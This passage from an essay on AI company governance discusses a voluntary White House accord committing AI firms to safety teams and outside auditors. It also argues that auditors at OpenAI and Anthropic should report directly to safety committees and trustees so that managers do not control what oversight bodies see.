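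Toner and McCauley lost the dispute, and one failed dismissal does not prove that every structure will fail. Their argument is strongest on competition, because even a perfectly designed board controls only one company. A rule that binds all developers reduces the risk that a rival will profit from one company's caution.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a modest step in that direction. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them may face little more than embarrassment.

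An audit could still help under any of the three models. At Meta or SpaceX, it could uncover problems the founder would prefer not to hear about, though nobody could outvote a founder who ignored them. At an investor-controlled company, it could give shareholders the facts they need to challenge the board. It may be most useful at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose guardians have real powers but depend on managers for information. The auditors would have to report directly to OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees, because if managers choose the auditors, set their questions and receive their reports first, they will still control what the guardians see.
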